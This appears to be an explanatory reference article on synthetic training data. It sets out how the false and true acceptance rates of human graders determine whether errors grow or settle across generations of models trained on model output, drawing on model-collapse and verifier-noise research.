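# How reliable human checking of synthetic training data must be to stop errors compounding

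## Training on model output and the people who check it

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model rather than by people. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a good deal of it. One model writes exercises, answers, explanations or computer code, and another model trains on them. Some of this output is wrong, so developers often have it checked first. A program called an automatic checker can do this for mathematics or code. For other material, a person called a grader often reads each item and accepts or rejects it. Graders make mistakes too, and the next model trains on any wrong answers they accept.

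Developers have several reasons to accept this risk. One is scarcity. *Language Generation with Replay*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes training runs so large that they may soon consume much of the public text online. Another is effort. According to *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for health care, data from a model take less work than data from experts but need fact-checking. Synthetic data can also fill gaps. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* lists long documents, less common languages and the use of tools such as web search as areas where human examples are hard or expensive to get. The whole arrangement depends on another claim in that article, that people find it much easier to verify an example than to write one.

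### Generate, grade, retrain

A model generates a batch of items, graders filter the batch, and the next model trains on what is left. Each round of this cycle is called a generation.

For *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, researchers used Google's Gemini to write 500,000 new medical questions modelled on exam questions, selected 200,000 of them for variety, and collected a larger model's answers as training data. If the process included human grading, a physician would then read each answer and decide whether to include it.

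For *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) had 160 physicians from 14 specialties review 362,130 medical questions over two months, each with an answer and written-out reasoning. The physicians scored items against a rubric and could correct them. A separate model also tried each question up to five times, and experts ruled on the 6.4% of items it failed every time. The final set kept 311,088 items, each approved by at least two clinicians. That makes at least 622,000 approvals, or about 3,900 per physician. With no days off, each physician would have given about 65 approvals a day, which is too fast to expect every verdict to be right.

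Ding and colleagues used their review for a single round of training. Errors can compound if the resulting model then writes the answers for the next round. If it has learned a wrong dose that the physicians missed, it may repeat that dose in many new answers, leaving the next graders with more errors than the previous ones had. But the errors die out if the graders catch enough of them.

### Model collapse

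The best-known experiment on training models in a loop used no graders. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and each later model on a dataset generated by the model before it.

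The researchers tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. It rose from 20 to 28 in the runs that kept none of the original articles. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data back in at every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

Later models produced more of the passages that the original model would have rated as likely, so the range of the text narrowed. They also produced a small but growing share of passages that the original would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits sorted by tail colour. Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. In its early stage, rare material disappears, and in its late stage, the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

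Rare material can vanish even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose one item in 10,000 concerns a particular rare disease, and each generation draws 10,000 items. The chance that a draw contains no case of the disease is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Such a model trained on that draw will give the disease a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Real models also introduce errors. Shumailov and colleagues point to the limited flexibility of any finite network and to the quirks of training procedures, which can add material that was never in the data.

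This was a small model even in 2024. As Transformer objected that year, the experiment also differed from company practice, because the researchers threw away the human data and never checked the quality of the synthetic data.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Discarding the old data matters a great deal. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data were themselves synthetic. The error on held-out stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

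A calculation with simple linear models shows why. Each generation adds noise. Under replacement, the noise from every generation counts in full, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the noise from generation *i* counts for only 1/*i*² as much, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. The protection comes from keeping the original data, and growing the dataset is not enough without it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested a dataset that grew every generation but contained only the latest model's output. The sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit, and their language models still got worse.

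The protection was weaker for images. In generators of human faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and minor details such as glasses tended to disappear.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later argued that the most alarming predictions of collapse depend on replacement, which they consider unrealistic for models that train on the web. The two papers share authors, so this judgment is not fully independent, but it is reasonable for web data because old pages mostly stay online.

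### How little real data is enough?

Work from 2026 has examined how much real data a loop needs. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, finds that a single data point can be enough for exponential families, which are probability distributions, such as the bell curve, that a few averages describe completely. Suppose the model is a set of biased coins. In each round, the coins are tossed many times, and a new model takes its biases from the results alone. Chance moves the biases up or down equally on average, and nothing pulls them back. Eventually each coin lands the same way on every toss in a round, and from then on the model can produce only that result.

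If each round also includes *m* observations from outside, the biases in many of these models settle into a stable spread around the truth, with a probability proportional to exp(−2*mD*), where *D* measures how far the model is from the outside source. Surprisingly, the amount of self-generated data does not appear in the formula. But the formula also implies that the spread is about as wide as the uncertainty from fitting a model to 2*m* real observations, so one outside point per round can keep a model from degenerating and still leave it very inaccurate.

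King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), says the single point prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues are more careful, writing that the effect depends on the details of the model and the data. The published version adds evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but the group has not yet tested large networks.

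Wang, Niu and Li (2026) proved in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* that a model still converges to the truth when real and synthetic data accumulate together, though a smaller share of real data can slow it down. After *t* rounds, the error is at most of the order of *t*^(−min(*p*, *α*)), where *α* is the real share of each new batch and *p* is the rate at which the model would learn from clean data. The bound gains a logarithmic factor when *p* and *α* are equal. When *p* = 1/2, a common value in statistics, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds if more than half of each batch is real, but 1,024 times as many if only a tenth is.

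*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) finds the same break at one half for the mean of bell-curve data. It also shows that the share of real data can shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of constant size, a fall like 1/log *t* is slow enough, but one like 1/√*t* is too fast.

In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) calculated how quickly old errors fade in a training loop for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Data did not accumulate across generations in their analysis. When training errors are small and a share *α* of each generation's data is fresh, an error from *m* generations back is multiplied by (1 − *α*)^(2*m*). With 10% fresh data, 81% of the divergence carries over to the next generation. If every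 generation adds the same amount, the total levels off at about five times one generation's contribution with 10% fresh data and about 1.3 times with 50%, though both figures hold only up to constant factors. In either case, the total does not fall to zero while each generation keeps adding errors.

All of these results assume that the real data are good. Wang and colleagues also proved that if the real samples keep coming from a biased source, the loop converges to the bias. Medical records with a systematic mistake, for example, would cause a model to keep reproducing that mistake.

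### Wrong items and missing items

These papers mostly measure the distance between a model's output and real-world data. That measure doesn't separate the disappearance of rare real data from the appearance of "hallucinated" data that the real world would not have produced. Both are among the eight definitions of model collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues counted in 28 papers. Either can occur without the other, and they need different remedies.

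In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on radiology reports, then trained each later generation only on reports written by the previous one. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer occurred in the sampled reports. A physician who read those reports one at a time, without the X-rays, might find nothing to reject, because the problem was the absence of reports that mentioned findings such as fractures.

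However, omissions can lead to false statements. In another experiment, He and colleagues had a model write reports about real chest X-rays, with each new generation again trained only on the previous one's reports. Over four generations, the rate at which it reported "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, while the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. The model had come to mention disease less often, and so it made false statements about sick patients, which a physician with the X-ray at hand could catch.

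Graders can therefore remove wrong items, such as a bad dose or a false all-clear, but they cannot add cases that no model wrote. A grader who rejects whatever looks unusual will make the loss of rare material worse. Restoring the missing cases takes real data or a deliberate effort to generate them.

None of the collapse experiments above was designed to test how often graders can accept wrong items, or reject right ones, before the wrong items multiply from one generation to the next.

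Asking how reliable checkers must be makes sense only if "wrong" is defined. Some errors are clear, such as an incorrect sum, a program that crashes, or a drug that is dangerous in combination with another the patient takes. But even in medicine, the error rate depends heavily on the standard used. In Ding and colleagues' rubric records, 0.44% of items got the lowest score for medical accuracy, and 5.8% got the lowest score for the structure of their reasoning. Counting the second group as wrong makes the error rate about thirteen times as high.

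Some questions have no right answer. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians reviewed 110 model-written dilemmas in which medical values conflict. They rejected 60. Of the remaining 50, they edited 24, and in 18 they changed the labels that recorded which values were at stake. Some of the edits corrected factual clinical details. Others rebalanced the choices, and two competent physicians could disagree about those edits without either being wrong. On such items, a grader's error rate can only measure how often the grader disagrees with a standard that someone chose.

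## How grading changes the share of errors, in one round and over many

Under a chosen standard, every item counts as right or wrong, and two rates describe how well a grader tells them apart. The true acceptance rate, *s*, is the probability that the grader accepts a right item, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, is the probability that the grader accepts a wrong one. In medical testing, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is one minus the specificity.

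The difference *s* − *f* is Youden's *J*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests. The commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a test with *J* = 1 is always correct, one with *J* = 0 provides no information, and one with a negative *J* is misleading. Someone who approves 90% of items without reading them has *s* = *f* = 0.9, so *J* = 0.

### The odds rule

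Suppose a model writes 1,000 items and 20% of them are wrong, so its error share *e* is 0.20. The grader accepts 90% of right items (*s* = 0.90) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.20), so it accepts 720 of the 800 right items and 40 of the 200 wrong ones. The next model trains on these 760 items, 5.3% of which are wrong.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of wrong items for each right one. Grading keeps a fraction *f* of the wrong items and a fraction *s* of the right ones, so it multiplies the odds by *f*/*s*:

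odds after grading = odds before grading × *f*/*s*

In the example, the odds of an error start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.20/0.90 gives 0.056, or one wrong item for every 18 right ones. Errors then make up *ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)*s*) of the items that pass grading.

Doctors use the same arithmetic to interpret a test, multiplying the odds of disease before the test by a likelihood ratio to get the odds afterwards. *A risk scoring model to predict progression of retinopathy of prematurity*, a paper on an eye disease of premature babies, describes this method. In grading, acceptance is the test result and *f*/*s* is the likelihood ratio. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) describes its checkers by the same two rates, written *φ* and *ψ*, and proves a threshold that depends on the same ratio.

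Under this rule, the share of errors after grading also depends on the share before it. If the same grader checks answers to hard questions, and 90% of those answers are wrong, the odds of an error fall from 9 to 2, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are still wrong. A batch with a modest average error share can contain many such questions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) provides evidence from mathematics, where human experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had passed. The more attempts the model had needed before the checker passed an answer, the larger the share of passed answers that were wrong. Language models that did the same re-marking underestimated how many were wrong.

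### False acceptances and false rejections

Only false acceptances put errors into the training data. If *f* is zero, every accepted item is correct, no matter how many correct items the grader rejects. False rejections mainly reduce the amount of data, and a developer can often make up for that by generating more.

Rejecting right items also raises the share of errors among accepted items, because *s*, the share of right items accepted, is in the denominator of *f*/*s*. For a reasonably good grader, the effect is small. In the example, lowering *s* from 0.90 to 0.80 rejects 80 more right items but increases the errors among accepted items only from 5.3% to 5.9%. Raising *f*, the share of wrong items accepted, by the same ten points, from 0.20 to 0.30, increases them to 7.7%.

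This makes *J* a poor predictor of how clean the data will be. The three graders below have the same *J* and grade the same 1,000 items, 200 of which are wrong.

| *s* | *f* | *J* | Items accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 860 | 7.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 760 | 5.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 610 | 1.6% |

The strictest grader leaves less than a quarter of the share of errors that the most lenient leaves. To accept 760 items, the strictest grader would have to read about 1,250 instead of 1,000, which seems worthwhile if items are easy to generate and there is time to read them.

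A developer who sets the graders' strictness by maximising *J* is also, perhaps unknowingly, weighting false acceptances against false rejections. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that this weighting depends on how common the condition being tested for is, which here means the share of items that are wrong. Maximising *J* treats one false acceptance as being as bad as four false rejections when 20% of items are wrong, and as bad as nineteen when 5% are wrong. Neither ratio necessarily reflects the harm that a wrong training item does.

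The amount of data left after filtering can matter too. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, trained a simple linear model to rate how similar two sentences are, on a scale from zero to five. The model generated 32,000 noisy ratings, and a filter kept those within a set distance of a human rating. Test error was lowest at an intermediate distance. A tighter filter kept ratings that were more accurate, but too few of them. The human ratings were also noisy, which may have affected the result.

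Reinforcement learning experiments show less clearly which mistake is worse. In this kind of training, a model generates several answers, an automatic checker scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write Python while deliberately corrupting the checker's verdicts. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the model scored 16.0 when most of the corruption was false rejections and 14.6 when most was false acceptances, with *J* at 0.3 in both cases. With clean verdicts it scored 20.8.

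*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) did not find that either false rejections or false acceptances were consistently worse. With 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, its model reached a peak score of 0.896, against 0.878 with the rates swapped. The order reversed with 50% false rejections and 15% false acceptances, where the peak was 0.860, against 0.886 with the rates swapped. These were mostly single runs, and the authors conclude that they do not establish a general preference.

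The results don't apply well to human graders who filter a dataset. In reinforcement learning, training pushes the model away from a wrongly rejected answer, whereas filtering only leaves that answer out of the dataset. False rejections should therefore do less harm in filtering than in these experiments.

### From one generation to the next

The odds rule is exact for a single round. The rule below for many rounds is a simplification made for this reference, and no one has proved that it holds for real models. It tracks only the error share from one generation to the next.

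When the current model's error share, *e*, is small, nearly all items are right, so the odds of an error nearly equal *e*. After grading, the error share is therefore about (*f*/*s*)*e*.

The next model trains on what is left. Even with flawless data it would make some mistakes, for example because the network is too small or the data don't cover every question. The share of these new errors is *d*. The model also learns mistakes from the wrong items left in its training data. The carry-over factor, *a*, is the number of percentage points these mistakes add to the model's error share for each percentage point of wrong items. If 1% of the items are wrong and this adds two points, *a* is 2.

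The next error share is therefore about *d* + *a*(*f*/*s*)*e*. Writing *R* for *af*/*s* gives

next error share ≈ *d* + *Re*

*R* is the number of errors in the next generation for each error in this one. It works like the reproduction number in epidemiology, which is the number of new infections that each infection causes.

The value of *a* has to be measured, and it depends on the kind of error. Scattered mistakes may contradict one another, so the correct items outweigh them and *a* is below 1. A false general rule could raise *a* above 1, as when a model learns a wrong drug dose and repeats it in many new answers.

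Applying the rule *t* times to a starting error share *e*₀ gives

*e*ₜ ≈ *R*ᵗ*e*₀ + *d*(1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ᵗ⁻¹)

If *R* is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − *R*), so the error share settles at *d*/(1 − *R*), whatever it was at the start. If *R* is above 1, both terms grow and the error share rises every round. If *R* is exactly 1, the share rises by *d* every round.

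If *a* is 2 and *d* is 2%, *R* for the grader in the first example is 2 × 0.20/0.90, or 0.44, and the error share should settle at about 3.6%. The exact odds rule, applied in each round, takes the share from 20% to 12.5%, 8.2% and 5.9% in the first three generations, and it eventually settles at 3.7%. The share stays above *d* because every generation adds new errors and the grader misses some of them.

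### How low the false acceptance rate must be

When *f* is below *s*/*a*, *R* is below 1, which stops small errors from growing, but the error share may still settle at many times *d*. To keep the settled share at or below twice *d*, a developer needs *R* to be at most one half, which halves the limit on *f*. For a grader who accepts 90% of right items, the limits are as follows.

| Carry-over factor *a* | *f* below which errors do not grow | Highest *f* that keeps the settled share within 2*d* | *J* at the stricter limit |
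|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.855 |

How reliable graders must be depends on *a*, which is how strongly the model picks up the errors it sees. When *a* is 1, a grader can accept almost half of all wrong items and still keep the settled share of errors within twice *d*. When *a* is 10, the limit is ten times stricter, and the grader can accept only about one wrong item in 22. These limits are proportional to *s*, so they are a third lower for a grader who accepts only 60% of right items.

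In the first row, *R* is below 1 whenever *f* is below *s*, so any grader who does better than chance can stop growth. Rad and colleagues derived the same boundary, *J* = 0, for reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction. In three model families, training did not cause wrong programs to multiply when the tests passed some wrong programs but still had a *J* above zero.

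Errors can still compound under a grader that is better than chance when *a* is larger. Suppose *a* is 2, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.5. This grader has a *J* of 0.4, and it cuts the share of errors in the data by nearly half in every round. But the next model then makes two errors for each one left, so *R* is 2 × 0.5/0.9, or 1.11. If the error share starts at 1% and each generation adds new errors of 0.5%, the share reaches about 14% after ten generations. Comparing the data before and after grading would miss this growth, because grading lowers the error share every time.

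Keeping old data slows the growth of errors but doesn't change the threshold of *R* = 1 above which they grow. The calculation above assumes that each new batch replaces the last. If developers instead keep every accepted synthetic item and add equal batches, each model trains on data with the average error share of all the batches so far. The error share still settles at the same level when *R* is below 1, but when *R* is above 1 it grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *t*^(*R* − 1) instead of *R*ᵗ. With *R* at 1.11 and no new errors, ten generations multiply the initial error share by about 2.9 if each batch replaces the last and by about 1.4 if developers keep them all.

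### Mixing in human data

Correct human-written material dilutes the errors that graders miss. If it makes up a share *h* of each training set, and accepted synthetic items make up the rest, the contamination falls by a factor of 1 − *h*. So does the reproduction number:

*R* = (1 − *h*)*af*/*s*

To stop errors from growing, the share of human data, *h*, must exceed 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the value without human data. For the failing grader above, *R* is 1.11, so *h* must be a little more than 10%. With 25% human data, *R* falls to 0.83 and the error share settles at six times *d*. With 50%, it settles at 2.25 times *d*. If *a* were 5 instead of 2, *h* would have to be more than 64% for this grader.

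Human data and better grading can therefore partly replace each other. Halving *f* from 0.50 to 0.25 has the same effect on *R* as making half of every training set human-written. Which is cheaper will depend on the field, but better grading could easily be cheaper where experts are scarce.

The human data must also be correct. If a share *u* of them is wrong, they add about *ahu* to the new errors in every generation, and grading the synthetic items does not reduce that amount. Wang and colleagues found this problem when a loop kept receiving real samples from a biased source.

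### Published recurrences of the same form

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derived a similar recurrence for a very simple language model, which predicts the next token by counting how often each token followed the same context in its training data. Each generation trains on a mixture: a share *α* comes from fresh real text and the rest from the previous model. Their measure of error, the risk, is the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. With *n* samples in every generation,

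risk of this model = initial risk + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(1 − *α*)² × risk of the previous model

The initial risk comes from estimating the probabilities from a finite sample. Each generation adds the same amount of risk again, so the initial risk corresponds to *d*. The multiplier on the old risk corresponds to *R*, and the risk settles at the initial risk divided by one minus the multiplier, just as errors settle at *d*/(1 − *R*). For large *n*, the multiplier is close to (1 − *α*)², the same factor by which old errors fade in diffusion models, so with 10% fresh data the risk again settles at about 5.3 times its initial level. With no fresh data, it rises to *n* times its initial level.

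The main difference is that the multiplier in this recurrence is always below 1. A model that counts tokens reproduces the frequencies in its training data on average, which is like fixing *a* at 1. The recurrence therefore cannot represent a model that turns one wrong item into several wrong answers. The token-counting model's errors also come from sampling, so the risk falls to zero with a fixed share of fresh data and ever larger batches. Larger batches don't help with items that graders wrongly accept, because the share of wrong items stays the same.

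Bakshi and Chakraborty also consider a filter. It tries to keep real items and discard synthetic ones, making a type I error when it rejects a real item, with probability *e*₁, and a type II error when it accepts a synthetic one, with probability *e*₂. The real share after filtering is

*α*(1 − *e*₁) / (*α*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *α*)*e*₂)

This is the odds rule again, with 1 − *e*₁ in place of *s* and *e*₂ in place of *f*. But the filter sorts items by origin, not correctness, so it would count a correct synthetic proof as contamination and a human author's false claim as clean data. In a synthetic-data loop, all the items are synthetic, and the grader has to judge which ones are correct.

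Their formula does account for the data lost to filtering. Suppose 10% of the data are real, *e*₁ is 0.1 and *e*₂ is 0.2. Filtering raises the real share to a third, which lowers the multiplier from 0.81 to 0.44. But it keeps only 27% of the items, and the smaller sample makes each new estimate noisier. By their large-sample approximation, the risk then settles at about 6.7 times the initial risk, compared with 5.3 times without the filter. The filter helps only if the developer collects more data to make up for the loss. With 3.7 times as many items, which restores the original sample size, the risk settles at 1.8 times its initial level.

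The authors also trained a small GPT-2-style model, with about 16 million parameters, on unfiltered film plot summaries, starting from scratch in each of ten rounds. Training on synthetic plots alone led to collapse. Adding a constant number of fresh plots each round to a growing dataset kept the model from getting much worse, and keeping the share of fresh plots constant made it better. The paper is inconsistent about whether that share was a quarter or three-quarters, so the experiment is better evidence that fresh plots help than of how large their share should be.

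Diffusion models follow a related pattern. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, analysed an error that remains even if training is perfect, because the process that removes noise has to stop slightly early, at a time *t*₀, and leaves some noise behind. Over many generations, this drives the loop towards a blurred version of the data. Each round multiplies the distance to that end state by at most √(1 − *α*) × *e*^(−*t*₀/2), where *e* is the mathematical constant. The powers of 1 − *α* differ between these papers because they measure distance differently. For a plain share of wrong items, the factor is 1 − *h*.

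Two analyses of linear regression come closer to grading, because their checkers judge the answers directly. Sheen and Zhou assume a checker that knows the truth and accepts any answer within a set tolerance of it. If the tolerance is tight enough and enough answers pass, the error inherited from the first model shrinks by a fixed factor per generation, while the error from new sampling stays bounded. This checker never accepts an answer outside the tolerance, so the result doesn't cover wrongly accepted answers, the mistakes that matter most with human graders.

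*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows for a mistaken checker. Old error again shrinks while new noise is added, but the error that shrinks is the distance to what the checker believes. A loop with a biased checker can therefore improve at first and then settle on the checker's bias. A grader who shares a misconception with the model will accept nearly every item that contains it, so for that error *f* is close to 1 and *R* is close to *a*/*s*, which is above 1 even when *a* is 1.

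### What the rule assumes

The expression *d* + *Re* assumes there is only one kind of error, which is not true in that case. A grader may catch almost every slip in arithmetic and miss most outdated medical advice. Each kind of error then has its own *f*, *a* and *R*, and one kind can grow while the average *R* looks safe.

The rule also treats *f* and *s* as constant. Gupta and Joshi report that one automatic checker, which worked without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so its false acceptance rate, *f*, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If *s* stayed at 0.9 and *a* at 2, *R* would rise from 0.71 to 1.84, and a checker that was adequate at the start would become inadequate as the models improved. The survey doesn't cover human graders, but they would probably be affected too, since a fluent, well-argued wrong answer is harder to spot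 than a clumsy one.

Treating *a* as fixed is also a simplification. A model may not reproduce a mistake that appears in one training item out of a hundred, but may reproduce it when it appears in one out of three. In that case *a* rises with the share of errors, and a loop that looks stable when that share is low can become unstable after a single bad batch.

Finally, the approximation is accurate only when *e* is small. At larger values it underestimates errors, because each additional error raises the share of accepted items that are wrong by more than the last. With *a* = 2, *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.4 and *d* = 2%, *R* is 0.89 and the simple formula gives a settled share of 18%. Under the exact odds rule, the share never settles. Starting from 2%, it passes 18% in the eleventh generation and 50% in the nineteenth. For these values of *a*, *s* and *d*, the share settles only if *f* is below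 about 0.36, rather than the 0.45 in the table. The formula is much more accurate at the stricter limit of *f* = 0.225, where it gives 4% and the exact share settles at 4.1%.

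## Is better than chance enough? The theorems and their assumptions

Under the rule above, a grader who is better than chance can still fail if the next model picks up errors strongly enough. Several published theorems are more generous. Some put the threshold at *J* = 0, and one allows most of the outside data to be wrong. The argument that any grader better than chance will do goes roughly like this:

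1. The model gives some right answers, so the grader has something to select.
2. A grader who is better than chance accepts a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so grading raises the share of right answers.
3. The grader's mistakes are random. Whether a wrong answer passes does not depend on what is wrong with it.
4. With enough data or enough training, random mistakes cancel out.
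5. The next model makes no more errors than its training data contain.
6. The grader does as well in later generations as in the first.
7. Errors therefore shrink from one generation to the next and eventually vanish.

A better-than-chance grader is guaranteed only to raise the share of right answers. Whether that stops errors compounding depends on the model, the data and the pattern of the grader's mistakes, and different theorems make different assumptions about these.

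### Outvoting the wrong answers

Feng and colleagues proved their threshold for a simple sorting task. Each item is a list of numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. A model labels the items and gets a share *e* of the labels wrong. A grader with rates *s* and *f* then accepts or rejects each label independently. A new model learns from the accepted labels by logistic regression, which here draws a straight boundary between the classes.

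With unlimited data, the outcome is all or nothing. The new model matches the best possible classifier on every item if *e* is below a breakdown point,

*p*\* = 1/(1 + *f*/*s*)

and contradicts it on every item if *e* is above that point. By the odds rule, right labels are in the majority among the accepted ones exactly when *e* is below *p*\*.

For a grader with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, *p*\* is about 82%. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 labels wrong, this grader accepts 160 of the wrong labels and 180 of the 200 right ones. With unlimited data, that slim majority is enough, because right and wrong labels shift the same boundary in opposite directions and the larger group determines the outcome.

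The amount of data matters because most labels in a small sample can be wrong by chance. Suppose 60% of accepted labels are right. Wrong labels are then the majority in 35% of samples of three, but in only about 2% of samples of 101. In the sorting task, a million labels are a million votes on one boundary. But when a language model learns drug doses, an item about one drug gives it little information about another. If a rare drug appears in three accepted items, its dose gets three votes, however large the whole dataset is.

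In this theorem, a grader that is better than chance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Without any grading, *f* equals *s* and *p*\* is 50%, so a model that is wrong 20% of the time needs no grader. The grader in the example is better than chance, with a *J* of 0.7, but it still fails on the hard questions described earlier, where 90% of the answers are wrong.

### Tests with more than two possible answers

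With two classes, an item has only one possible wrong label, but most questions have many possible wrong answers. Feng and colleagues also tested a task of that kind. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are five numbers that characterise each matrix. They used 200,000 examples and counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true value.

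The model's usual answers were right 20.2% of the time. When it proposed 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate it rated most likely was right for only 19.2%, so the model often failed to pick out a right answer it had produced.

The researchers then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of its answers. A simulated checker kept every right answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. Without checking, the new model was worse than the old one, even with 50 times as much data. With perfect checking, accuracy nearly doubled. At the largest data size, the new model overtook the old one when *p*\* reached about 0.65, which means the checker could let through about 54% of the wrong answers.

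Feng and colleagues describe that value as close to the old model's error rate, and so consistent with the theorem. But an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%, at which the theorem would predict failure. About two-thirds of the accepted answers would have been wrong, and the new model still improved. A likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another and are often near misses, so they don't reinforce one another as wrong labels do in the two-class task. Correct answers may therefore outweigh scattered errors more easily than the theorem suggests.

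Their test on news summaries gives a reason to choose graders carefully. They trained Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise the whole collection. They compared ways of selecting these summaries for training, and choosing those that shared the most words with the professional summaries worked best. A model trained on the top eighth by this measure did better than one trained on all the professional summaries.

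The newer Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was no better than random choice at selecting which of Llama-2's summaries to train on. Llama-2's own selection did improve on the original model, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn from. Each model kept the summaries that were most predictable to it, without reading and judging them. The result is weak evidence of how well a human expert would grade, but it shows that skill at a task can be a poor guide to skill at selecting training data for it.

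### Why the sign of *J* matters in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, *J* = 0 is the threshold, at least in the simplest theory. Rad and colleagues consider a model that makes several attempts at one problem, each wrong with probability *e*. A noisy checker rewards a right attempt with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*, so the average reward is *J* higher for right attempts.

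The training method, called GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the group from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, *σ*. Right attempts therefore have an average advantage of *J*/*σ* over wrong ones. Training makes attempts with an advantage more likely, and the error probability changes at the rate

d*e*/d*t* = −*η*(*J*/*σ*)*e*²(1 − *e*)²

where *η* sets the size of the training steps. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. Errors decline when *J* is positive and take over when it is negative. If *e* is exactly 1, nothing changes, because a model that never solves a problem has no right attempts to reinforce.

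Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to mean that noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. They estimate that a checker with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

That conclusion depends on how the developer trains the model. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Rad and colleagues show that the error probability then settles between zero and the earlier version's level. The weaker the signal from the checker, the less the model improves, so noise affects the end point as well as the speed.

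They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on 10,239 Python problems without the penalty. They tested each program the model wrote, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After training, it solved 18.6% with *J* at 0.7, 13.4% with *J* at 0, and 0.16% with *J* at −0.1. Some of that last fall may be an artefact, because programs that exceeded the length limit earned no reward, which could have pushed the effective *J* below −0.1.

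The experiment supports the predicted direction but not the claim about the end point. Training lasted only 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the long run. They also take the greater harm from false acceptances at the same *J* as support for their formulas. But so short a run can neither confirm nor refute the formulas, because they predict the opposite late in training, when errors should fall like 1/*t*² if the checker makes only false acceptances and like 1/*t* if it makes any false rejections.

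The equation also applies to each problem separately. If a checker has a *J* of 0.9 on nine-tenths of the problems and −0.2 on the rest, training would make the model worse on that last tenth, even though the checker's average *J* is 0.79.

### Graders with a mistaken belief

The theorems so far assume that the checker's mistakes are random. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues made them systematic. They reused the sorting task, but the checker accepted a label only if it agreed with the checker's own boundary, which was tilted 15 degrees from the true one. Training on about 10,000 accepted labels then gave better results than training on more.

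A likely explanation is that the checker's mistakes all lie in the wedge between the two boundaries. In that wedge, it accepts every wrong label and rejects every right one. With little data, the new model's boundary is too imprecise for the tilt to matter much, but with more data the model learns the tilt.

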